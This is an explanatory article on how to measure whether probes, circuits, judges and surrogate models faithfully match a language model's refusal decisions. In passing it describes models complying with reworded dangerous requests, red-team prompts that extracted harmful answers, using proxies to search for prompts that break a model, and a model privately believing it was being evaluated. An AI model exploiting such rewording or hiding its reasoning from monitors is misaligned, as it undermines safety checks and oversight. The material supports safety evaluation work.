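# Measuring whether an extracted proxy matches a language model's safety decision

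## What a safety proxy is and what it could be faithful to

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the network passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers, and the last layer's activations determine which token is likely to come next. Developers first train the network on a very large amount of text, then train it further to work as an assistant. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions, typically with a short apology.

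A model's safety decision is whether it refuses, complies or helps in part with a given prompt. A safety proxy is any predictor that stands in for this decision and is simpler or needs less compute than the model itself, which is called the target model. Fidelity is how well the proxy matches what the target model does, including its mistakes. For example, if the target model answers a dangerous question, a faithful proxy outputs "comply".

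### Why anyone wants a stand-in

The plainest reason to use a proxy is cost, since screening every prompt with a second language model is expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the normal running cost. They trained small classifiers on activations that the main model already computes. These classifiers did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation.

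Auditors use proxies for a different reason. Before a model's release, they want to know what it is inclined to do, including things that never appear in its text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable sentences. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. Other people want to understand why a model refuses certain requests, and a short list of rules is easier to read than billions of weights. Proxies also help with robustness testing, since a tester can search for prompts that fool a proxy that takes less compute to run, then try them on the real model.

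Developers already use similar tools for many sorts of unwanted behaviour besides bad refusals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to monitoring activations because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. It is less clear how far anyone can rely on them. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

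### The main kinds of proxy

The most common kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on the target model's activations. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a typical one. They took the activation vector $h$ at a single token position and computed

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(W^{T}h + b)$$

where $W$ is a learned list of weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With only 256 training examples the probe passed 95% accuracy on held-out ones. The refusals in the training set came from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, and the normal answers came from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. The two classes therefore differed in topic as well as in decision, and a probe could reach that score by picking up either. A single neuron can do a similar job with no training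 at all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, and found that they generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Researchers can also build a classifier out of part of the model. One way is to retrain only the final layer to output "harmful" or "not", which Cunningham and colleagues found worked about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. Another is to find the components that produce refusals and keep only those. *SafeEvo* (2026) describes such circuits in pretrained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each circuit has under 1% of the model's parameters and can produce refusals by itself. However, a circuit's refusal rate doesn't measure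 its fidelity to the full model, because each could refuse 60% of a set of prompts without refusing the same ones.

An external model is a separate classifier trained on a record of which prompts the target model refuses, so it needs no access to activations. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains such a classifier on a safe model's decisions. The classifier then assigns refusal probabilities to a much larger set of prompts, because running a reasoning model on all of them would take too long. These probabilities are the training signal for a second, unsafe model, so that model is also trained on the classifier's errors.

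An interpretable surrogate is a human-readable stand-in for the model. The standard example is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the prompt (does it name a weapon? does it ask for steps?) that ends in "refuse" or "comply". People accept some loss of fidelity in return for seeing how the tree reached its output. If the loss is large, the path through the tree still explains the tree's output but may have little to do with how the model decides.

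The remaining option is to show the model the prompt in a separate conversation and ask whether it would refuse. This saves little money because it takes a full call to the model, but it works on models whose activations are private.

### Three targets that people confuse

A proxy could match harm labels, the target model's observed decision, or the internal process that computed that decision from the prompt. A harm label is a judgement about the prompt, made by a person or by a classifier trained to imitate people. The observed decision is what the target model did when it received the prompt.

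*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives a prompt for which these differ. The prompt is a request, in the dry wording of an engineering exercise, for the electrical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full. The model flatly refused when the request was reworded to open with "Tell me how to", although both versions were requests for the same information.

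A human labeller might mark the dry version harmful because a full answer amounts to working instructions. A classifier trained on such labels would then output "harmful", which matches the label but is wrong about o3, which complied. A keyword rule fitted to o3's past answers might output "comply" because the phrase "tell me how to" is missing. That rule would be right about o3's decisions on both the dry version and the reworded one. But o3's written reasoning treats the dry version as a technical calculation and the reworded version as a question of weapons policy, so the rule probably doesn't capture how o3 reached its decisions, and it may fail if the wording changes again. A probe could fail in the opposite way, by detecting a real internal sign of danger that was outweighed on this prompt.

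The right target for a proxy depends on its job. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built all predict harm labels. Their training set held about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and the labels don't indicate what the guarded model would have done. Harm labels are the correct target for a filter. For example, about 2,500 of the test prompts came from red-teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) who had used them to get a harmful answer out of a model. A proxy perfectly faithful to the attacked model would output "comply" on all of these prompts, so a filter based on it would miss them.

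To explain refusals or find prompts that break the model, a researcher needs a proxy that matches the model's observed decision. Predictions that hold up after retraining or against a new style of attack probably require a proxy that matches the model's internal process, and establishing that match requires a causal test.

The human label and the model's decision also differ when the model refuses a prompt labeled harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces many unnecessary refusals to wording that harmless prompts share with harmful training examples. A "refusal trigger" is the phrasing left after the explicitly harmful words are removed from such an example. The harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to these triggers in activation space than the ones it answered. Neither the label nor the decision records the resemblance that caused the refusal.

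Some refusals are not obviously about harm. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63% of them, but only 15% after the researchers erased political information from its internal representations. Some of that drop may be due to general damage to the model, because the same erasure stopped LlamaGuard 3, a model built to flag unsafe text, from producing usable output. Before the erasure, LlamaGuard 3 flagged 44% of the prompts as unsafe, while PromptGuard, another guard model, flagged 96% as malicious. Some of the gap between the two guards is due to their different categories. Still, a researcher who used either one to estimate how often Llama refuses would have been about 20 percentage points too low or more than 30 too high.

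### Two meanings of "benign"

Papers often report fidelity on a "benign" set, but the word has two meanings. In work on attacks, it tends to mean that nobody has altered the prompts to fool the model, so the set can include both harmless and openly harmful requests. Elsewhere it means harmless. Yuan and colleagues use it for prompts that are clearly not harmful, in contrast to "dual-use" and "malicious" ones. "Ordinary test set" is a clearer name for the unaltered mixture.

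The choice of test prompts can determine the agreement score. In an invented example, a model refuses 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts. A proxy that always outputs "comply" agrees with the model on 990 prompts, or 99%, but misses every refusal. On an ordinary test set of 500 harmless and 500 openly harmful prompts, where the model refuses 10 of the harmless prompts and 480 of the harmful ones, the same proxy's agreement falls to 51%. A detector that labels every prompt's harmfulness correctly, but contains no information about this model, agrees on 970 prompts, or 97%. High agreement on the mixed set therefore doesn't show whether a proxy tracks the model's decisions or only the harmfulness of the prompts.

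Live traffic looks more like the harmless set. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that harmful prompts make up a negligible share of it, so 99% agreement on live traffic may be very weak evidence that a proxy matches the model's decision. Harmless sets designed to look dangerous are an exception, because models refuse some of those prompts.

### Whether there is one decision to predict

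All of this assumes that each prompt has one safety decision, but newer training methods have made that modelling assumption less accurate.

Under the older approach the assumption was close to a description of the training. In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company's public summary of its change of method, a refusal-trained model either complies fully or refuses, according to how harmful the prompt appears. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI moved to training that judges the output instead. Yuan and colleagues describe three response modes: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that keeps to high-level guidance, and a refusal that gives a reason and points to alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, where the model learns from scored answers, the reward is

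$$r = h \cdot s$$

with helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ each between 0 and 1. Nothing in that product rewards refusing as such. A seriously unsafe answer earns zero, and a curt refusal earns little because $h$ is low. Safe partial help can beat both.

On the pyrotechnics prompt, GPT-5 opened with "Sorry" and declined to give specifications. It then listed the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for a vendor. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the labelling rule, and a proxy with only two outputs cannot represent this mix of refusal and help.

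Mixed answers were common before this change too. Yadav and colleagues separately counted partial refusals, which are answers that contain an objection but still help. These made up 3% to 22% of responses across their seven models. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs had the highest rate. It refused 26% of prompts outright and another 22% partially, so its refusal rate is 26% or 48%, depending on whether partial refusals count. That choice alone could change a proxy's agreement score by up to 22 percentage points.

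Researchers disagree about how much the middle ground between refusing and helping matters. Yin and colleagues leave out fake refusals and ambiguous answers because they think a good model should either refuse clearly or help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) falls somewhere between that view and OpenAI's. Its method preserves the refusal boundary but changes the response to include an explanation and something constructive. A two-way proxy would still have a definite decision to predict, though refusals become harder to recognise from their text.

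A model can also change course during a response. It can apologise and then supply what the user asked for, or start to answer and stop. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can change course before the answer begins. Yin and colleagues ran their probe along the whole of that working on harmful prompts. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score climbed and levelled off at about the same level as in well-aligned ones. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, the fixed template text that closes the reasoning, and the models tended to comply. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the score fell less and the models refused more often. A fidelity score for such a probe therefore depends on the token at which the probe is read. On the same prompt, the probe can indicate refusal for most of the reasoning and shift towards compliance just before the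 answer starts.

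## How the model's own decision is recorded

To score a proxy, a researcher needs a record of what the target model decided on each prompt. The researcher chooses the prompts, samples answers from the model, classifies each answer as refusal, partial refusal or compliance, and reduces the results to one label per prompt. Each step can add errors. An agreement score compares the proxy with these labels, so a wrong label lowers the proxy's score even when the proxy predicted the model's decision correctly.

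The size of this effect is easy to work out for two-way labels if the label's errors are unrelated to the proxy's. If the proxy matches the model's real decision on a share $a$ of prompts, and the label is wrong on a share $e$, the measured agreement is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The second term covers prompts where the proxy and the label are both wrong and so agree. A proxy that is 95% faithful scores 86% against labels that are 10% wrong. Errors shared by the proxy and the labels can instead raise the score. For example, a proxy trained on labels from a keyword list may learn to repeat the list's mistakes, which then count as correct.

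### The wording of the prompt

A recorded decision holds only for the prompt as the model received it, including any instructions about the answer's format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) posed 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama 3.1 8B. The model almost never refused, even on questions it refused most of the time when the researchers removed the answer options. The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, which cut the probability of a typical refusal opening from about 0.5 to 0.05 on those often-refused questions. A proxy that always outputs "comply" would match decisions recorded this way almost perfectly.

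### Sorting the answers

Sorting answers by searching them for phrases like "I cannot" takes the least computation. The main alternative is a judge, a language model that reads each answer and labels it. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 200 answers from 32 models asked to design toxic proteins. Two people labelled every answer. They agreed on 90.5%, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81, and settled the rest by discussion. In the end, they labelled 94 answers as refusals.

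| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Precision | Recall | Refusals recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 77.5% | 0.54 | 93.0% | 56.4% | 57 |
| Judge trained on human labels | 90.0% | 0.80 | 87.0% | 92.6% | 100 |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 94.0% | 0.88 | 97.7% | 89.4% | 86 |

Precision is the share of recorded refusals that were real, and recall is the share of real refusals that the method found. The phrase list missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly because the models refused indirectly. A proxy that matched the models' decisions perfectly would score 77.5% against the list, and nearly all its apparent errors would be real refusals that the list missed.

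The trained judge made about twice as many errors as a typical annotator, even though its kappa of 0.80 is close to the humans' 0.81. The humans' kappa measures how well the two annotators agreed with each other, while the judge's measures how well it agreed with the settled labels. The annotators agreed on 181 answers and had to settle only 19, so on average they must have matched the settled labels about 95% of the time. The trained judge matched them 90% of the time.

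Other validations report similar or better scores. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge matched human labels on 95 of 100 answers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) also shows where the errors fall. Three judges voted on 50 answers that three people had also labelled, and the vote matched the human majority on 45. All five errors were among the 11 answers on which the people disagreed, and in each case the judges recorded a refusal where most people saw none. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many ambiguous answers the validation set contains.

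The reliability of a judge's labels also depends on the target model. Yadav and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority vote of three judges, one of which was GPT-4o. The labels matched the vote on 97% of answers from Llama 8B but only 86% of those from OLMo 7B. A proxy could therefore look less faithful to OLMo just because OLMo's labels are noisier.

Quan and colleagues estimated how much their judge's errors mattered by recomputing their results 10,000 times, each time adding random label errors at the judge's measured rates. Their main result, the share of prompts that yielded a plausible toxic protein, moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Fidelity studies probably can't count on the same robustness. When Quan and colleagues' judge mistook a refusal for compliance, later checks usually found no protein sequence and discarded the answer. A fidelity score has no later checks,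 so the judge's errors affect it directly.

### Partial refusals and other disputed answers

Some disagreement comes from how refusal is defined. The guidelines in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* count an answer as a refusal if it declines the central request, openly or implicitly, but not if it attempts the request with warnings or says the task is impossible. Yadav and colleagues count "I don't know" as a complete refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, study refusal as part of a wider class that includes responses to requests beyond the model's abilities. The reply "I can't open that link" could therefore be a refusal in one record and not in another, and a model asked to predict its own refusals may apply yet another definition.

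When researchers merge partial refusals into either refusals or compliance, their choice affects both a model's refusal rate and how consistent the model looks. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four models, varying the randomness of the sampling. With all three labels, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial refusals as compliance and to 11.4% when they were counted as refusals.

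Judges also differ in how readily they call an answer a refusal. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label about 35,000 answers. They agreed on 89.1%, but kappa was only 0.62. Llama recorded a refusal in 2,520 cases where Claude recorded partial or full compliance, and the reverse happened 203 times, so these errors won't average out over a large test set.

Judging whether an answer is harmful is harder still. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two judges label answers from 21 models. The judges' estimates of how often each model refuses harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The correlation may be weak partly because many models have rates near zero, where small differences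 change the ranking. The judges disagreed mostly on answers with disclaimers or indirect help.

One of the researchers also checked 50 answers on which the judges reportedly disagreed, and agreed with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. These counts can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, because the researcher's label can match at most one judge on each answer. The check is therefore weak evidence about which judge to trust.

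*Blind Refusal* (2026) found the same gap between the two kinds of question. Its judge agreed closely with two reviewers on whether a model helped, deflected or flatly refused (kappas of 0.891 and 0.933), but much less on whether the answer was harmful (0.557 and 0.495). A fidelity study's labels are therefore likely to be more reliable if they record whether the model helped. The main two-way label in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit is less suitable because it counts both refusals and harmless answers as "safe".

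### Judges on unusual answers

Most validation of judges uses answers to ordinary prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on answers that four models gave to plain harmful requests and to requests altered by four kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 answers on a scale from 1 (open refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. The raters ignored whether the instructions in an answer would work, so the scale mostly tracks compliance. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

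However, the people rated only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy on a full set of answers would probably be much higher. The alterations also may not be the main problem, since one judge scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests. The study does show that a label of "comply" from one judge is weak evidence on this kind of test. Asking more judges may not help, because on some types of request the judges were nearly unanimous and still usually wrong.

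### The ceiling on agreement

Even perfect labels would not let a proxy reach 100%, because the model itself is partly random. Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Suppose the model refuses a prompt with probability $p$. Two independent runs both refuse with probability $p^2$ and both comply with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability

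$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.7$ this is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%.

A proxy can match a run of the model more often than a second run does. If the proxy outputs "refuse" with probability $q$, it matches a run with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. This is linear in $q$, so it is highest at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, and the best proxy always outputs the more likely decision. That proxy matches a run with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is 70% in the example.

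The ceiling for a whole test set is the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$ over its prompts. For example, if the model always makes the same decision on 80 of 100 prompts and refuses the other 20 with probability 0.7, the ceiling is 94%. If 5% of the labels are also wrong, the ceiling falls to 89.6% under the earlier formula, so a proxy that scores 89% has almost no room to improve.

This limit applies to proxies that receive only the prompt. A probe that reads activations after the model has written its first few words can exceed the limit because it has access to part of the random outcome.

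Larsen's data give a rough idea of real ceilings. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common label from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The 90.3% figure is probably too high because five runs are so few. If a model refuses exactly half the time, the true ceiling is 50%, but the more common label in five runs covers 69% of them on average. The figure also depends on the judge, and was 92.6% at temperature 1.0 when Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the responses.

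The choice of prompts matters far more. Across all temperatures, the most common label covered 99% of runs for prompts about self-harm but only 57% for prompts about copyrighted text. Agreement of 60% between the proxy and the model would therefore be poor on the self-harm prompts but about as good as possible on the copyright prompts.

A researcher can raise the highest agreement possible between the proxy and the model by using the majority label from many runs as the reference. The proxy then has to match the model's usual decision. This is a reasonable target, but a user gets only one run, which may produce a different decision.

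### What temperature 0 hides

Many studies avoid randomness by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Al Hasan and Biswas did this for more than 7 million answers. This setting gives each prompt one label, but a prompt that the model would refuse 51% of the time at normal settings can get the same label as one it would refuse 99% of the time.

The label at temperature 0 can be the model's less likely decision. For example, a hypothetical model at temperature 1.0 might open with "Sure" 40% of the time and then comply, and open with "I" or "Sorry" 30% of the time each and then refuse, for a total refusal rate of 60%. At temperature 0, the same model always opens with "Sure" and complies.

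Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the noise either. Larsen found that five runs at temperature 0 gave identical text for 73.4% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. He suspects that tiny rounding differences in the hardware cause the variation. The judge also added noise, giving mixed labels to nine of the 154 Qwen prompts with five identical answers. It was running at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed and would be easy to avoid.

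### Graded targets

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how close the decision was, so some researchers record a number instead. The most direct one is the refusal rate, the share of repeated runs in which the model refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues ran each open-ended question 10 times on Llama and grouped the questions by refusal rate.

Ten runs give only a coarse estimate of the refusal rate. With a true rate of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes 84 runs. A prompt that the model refuses 5% of the time has a 60% chance of being recorded as "never refused" after ten runs. Errors in sorting the answers also affect the measured rate.

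The refusal margin avoids both repeated sampling and judges. It compares the scores that the model gives to typical first words of refusals with those for typical first words of compliance. One common form is

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$ as the start of its answer, $R$ is a list of refusal openings and $C$ a list of compliance openings. A positive margin favours refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses lists that include "I", "Sorry" and "cannot" on one side and "Sure", "Here" and "Step" on the other. *Steering to Say No* (2026) compares the refusal tokens with all other tokens, which removes the need for a second list.

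The margin's accuracy depends on its word lists, and models differ in how they refuse. Qwen3 8B sometimes starts with "As a language model", but the refusal list in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* does not contain "As". On Llama 3.1 8B, Epifantsev and colleagues found that "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other answers. But they had identified refusals by searching for phrases like "I cannot", which mostly start with "I", so the 99.5% partly follows from their method. Refusals phrased differently would have counted as compliance. Even by their own labels, about 13% of the answers that opened with "I" were not refusals, because other answers far outnumbered refusals.

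Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) checked a similar score against labels based on complete answers in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. Their score was the log-probability that Llama 3.2 3B opens with "I can't", which begins about 88% of its refusals. The score ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only 76% of the time, so a proxy that predicted it perfectly would still often be wrong about what the model did. They also report that the probability was very low even on prompts the model refused, which is odd for such a common opening and may point to a problem with the measurement.

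A margin at the first token also misses any change of course later in the answer, as in GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics prompt. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) computes the margin at every token, which can detect such changes. This margin is noisier, because the paper's word lists are split into tokens, such as digits, that also appear in harmless text.

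## Fidelity scores used for surrogate explanations and copied models

After recording the target model's decisions, a researcher compares them with the proxy's outputs. Most of the scores for this comparison come from two older fields. In explainable AI, researchers fit a simple surrogate to a complicated model so that people can understand it. In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to someone else's model and trains a copy on the answers.

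### Fidelity, accuracy and equivalence

The most general definition comes from model extraction. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define the fidelity of a copy $\hat{O}$ to an original model $O$ as

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[S(\hat{O}(x), O(x))\right]$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs and $S$ is a similarity function, a rule for when two outputs count as similar. Fidelity is then the probability that copy and original give similar outputs on an input drawn from $D$.

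Anyone measuring fidelity has to choose both $D$ and $S$. Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement for $S$, which counts two outputs as similar if they put the same class first. Their choice of $D$ depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a copy with the same everyday mistakes would use ordinary data, while one who wants to design attacks on the original would care more about altered inputs. Jagielski and colleagues also measured agreement on altered inputs. A claim that a proxy has 95% fidelity is therefore incomplete without the prompts and the similarity rule. For a safety proxy, we also have to decide whether an output of "comply" matches a partial refusal under that rule.

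Task accuracy replaces the original model's output with the true label $y$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\hat{O}(x) = y\right]$$

For a safety proxy, $y$ would be a harm label. If the original model makes mistakes, a copy with perfect fidelity repeats them, so it can't also have perfect accuracy.

The two measures are still closely tied when both models are accurate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives limits on how often two models can disagree. If their error rates are $e$ and $e'$, they must disagree on at least $|e - e'|$ of inputs and can disagree on at most $e + e'$ (or on all of them, if that sum exceeds 1). In the invented test set of 500 harmless and 500 openly harmful prompts, the target model departed from the harm labels on 3% of prompts. A harm detector that mislabels 2% of the 1,000 prompts will agree with the model on 95% to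 99% of them, even if it has nothing to do with the model.

Functional equivalence, the strictest standard, requires the same output on every possible input, so an equivalent copy has a fidelity of 1 on any distribution. A test set can disprove equivalence with a single disagreement but can't prove it. Jagielski and colleagues show that, even with both sets of weights, testing whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time as the networks grow. Their proof builds two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a puzzle in which some numbers from a list must add up to a given total. Finding a difference between the networks is then as hard as solving the puzzle.

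This is a worst-case result, and many pairs of networks are easy to tell apart. Nobody expects a probe or a short decision tree to match a language model on every prompt. But the result means evidence of fidelity will almost always come from samples of prompts, so it holds only for prompts like the ones sampled. Equivalence also wouldn't show that two networks work the same way inside. For example, reordering a network's neurons leaves every output unchanged. So does doubling the weights going into one neuron and halving those coming out, for the common type of neuron that Jagielski and colleagues study.

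### Scores that compare labels

Label agreement is the easiest score to compute. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, use it to score a small decision tree against the model it explains:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's decision on input $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the surrogate's, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The formula gives their raw agreement.

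Raw agreement weights every prompt equally, which is a problem if one decision is rare. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 prompts, and a proxy predicts 40 refusals, 20 of them correctly.

| | Proxy flags | Proxy doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Model complies | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The proxy and the model agree on 950 of 1,000 prompts (20 refused and 930 answered), so raw agreement is 95%. A proxy that never flags anything would also score 95%, because it would match the model on all 950 prompts the model answered, even though it would miss every refusal.

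Per-class fidelity measures agreement separately for refusals and answers. Of the 50 prompts that the model refused, the proxy flagged 20, so its recall of refusals is 40%. Of the 950 that the model answered, the proxy left 930 unflagged, or about 98%. The proxy that never flags scores 0% on refusals and 100% on answers. Researchers can also divide the prompts by their true labels, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of methods for evaluating explanations. For a safety proxy, that would mean reporting agreement on harmful and harmless prompts separately. These groups differ from the refused and answered prompts because a model answers some harmful prompts and refuses some harmless ones.

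Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a proxy that flags everything finds every refusal. F1 guards against this by combining recall with precision, the share of the proxy's flags that are correct. In the table, precision is 20 out of 40, or 50%, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 20}{50 + 40} \approx 0.44$$

The F1 score is twice the number of prompts that both the proxy and the model refuse, divided by the number the proxy refuses plus the number the model refuses. A proxy that never refuses scores 0.

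F1 does not use the 930 prompts on which the model and the proxy both comply. If a researcher added 10,000 harmless prompts that the model answers and the proxy does not flag, raw agreement would rise from 95% to 99.5%, but F1 would stay at 0.44. Ignoring these prompts is useful if the aim is to predict refusals. But F1 depends on which decision counts as positive, and the same proxy scores 0.97 when compliance does. The F1 of an uninformative proxy also varies with the refusal rate. A proxy that flags everything scores 0.10 on these 1,000 prompts, but would score 0.66 on the mixed test set, where the model refuses 490 of 1,000. Kappa deals with this more directly by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

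### Scores that compare probabilities

If the model refuses a prompt 55% of the time and the proxy puts the probability of refusal at 45%, their labels differ even though the probabilities are close. If the proxy put it at 99%, it would be badly overconfident, but the labels would match. Scores based on probabilities can detect this overconfidence, but they need a graded target such as a refusal rate or a refusal margin.

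A common choice is $R^2$, the coefficient of determination. With $p_i$ for the model's refusal probability on prompt $i$, $q_i$ for the proxy's, and $\bar{p}$ for the model's average,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}$$

A perfect proxy scores 1, one that outputs the model's average refusal rate for every prompt scores 0, and anything worse is negative. With the table's yes-or-no decisions coded as ones and zeros, the numerator is 50 and the denominator is 47.5, so the proxy with 95% agreement has an $R^2$ of about −0.05. The proxy that never flags has the same score, so $R^2$ doesn't distinguish the two either, but it does show that both do slightly worse than guessing 5% for every prompt.

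Noise in the target lowers the highest possible $R^2$. If the true refusal rates in a test set are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a researcher estimates each from ten runs, a proxy that outputs every true rate exactly would score only about 0.83, because the small number of runs adds noise to the estimates. If the true rates were spread evenly from 0 to only 0.1, the limit would fall to about 0.15, because the rates would vary so little that most of the variation in the estimates would be noise.

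Some researchers instead use the squared correlation between the proxy's scores and the model's, usually written $r^2$. It is easy to confuse with $R^2$ but less strict. A proxy that overstates every score by the same amount still gets an $r^2$ of 1, and so does one whose scores are exactly reversed. Because $r^2$ ignores differences in scale, it is useful for comparing models that score on different scales, but a proxy with a high $r^2$ may still flag far too many prompts or far too few.

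The mix of prompts can also inflate $r^2$. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, studied when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared the models' log-odds, a measure of how strongly each model favours one answer. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, $r^2$ was 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 over those whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 over those whose correct answer was "false". Much of the overall score came from the two models agreeing on the answer rather than on how clear each case was. A safety proxy tested on harmless and openly harmful prompts together could get a high $r^2$ in the same way, even if it poorly predicts which harmful prompts the model is likely to answer.

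In a stricter comparison, Chlenski and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and checked whether the two models' log-odds changed by similar amounts. Across all pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.72 for the log-odds but only 0.45 for these changes, so models that agreed on an answer often relied on different parts of the text. Part of that gap comes from the same inflation, because the gap narrowed when the researchers separated the questions by true answer, and it reversed on questions that both models got right. The method would be easy to apply to refusals. A researcher could delete a phrase such as "tell me how to" and check whether the proxy's refusal score changes as the model's does.

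Other scores treat each pair of outputs as two probability distributions and measure the distance between them. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, use the squared Hellinger distance for classifiers. For a two-way decision it is

$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{pq} - \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for certainty in opposite directions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

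$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

and has no upper limit. For the prompt that the model refuses 55% of the time, a proxy probability of 45% gives a squared Hellinger distance of 0.005 and a KL divergence of 0.02. A proxy probability of 99% gives 0.20 and 1.39. Both scores therefore rank the proxy with the wrong label as much the better of the two.

KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance differ most on rare events. If a model refuses a prompt 1% of the time and the proxy gives refusal a probability of exactly zero, the KL divergence is infinite, while the squared Hellinger distance is only 0.005. One such prompt makes the average KL divergence infinite but hardly affects the average squared Hellinger distance. The reverse case, in which the model answers a dangerous prompt 1% of the time and the proxy gives compliance a probability of zero, matters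 more for safety. KL divergence also changes if the model and the proxy swap places in the formula. Klabunde and colleagues describe a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays finite.

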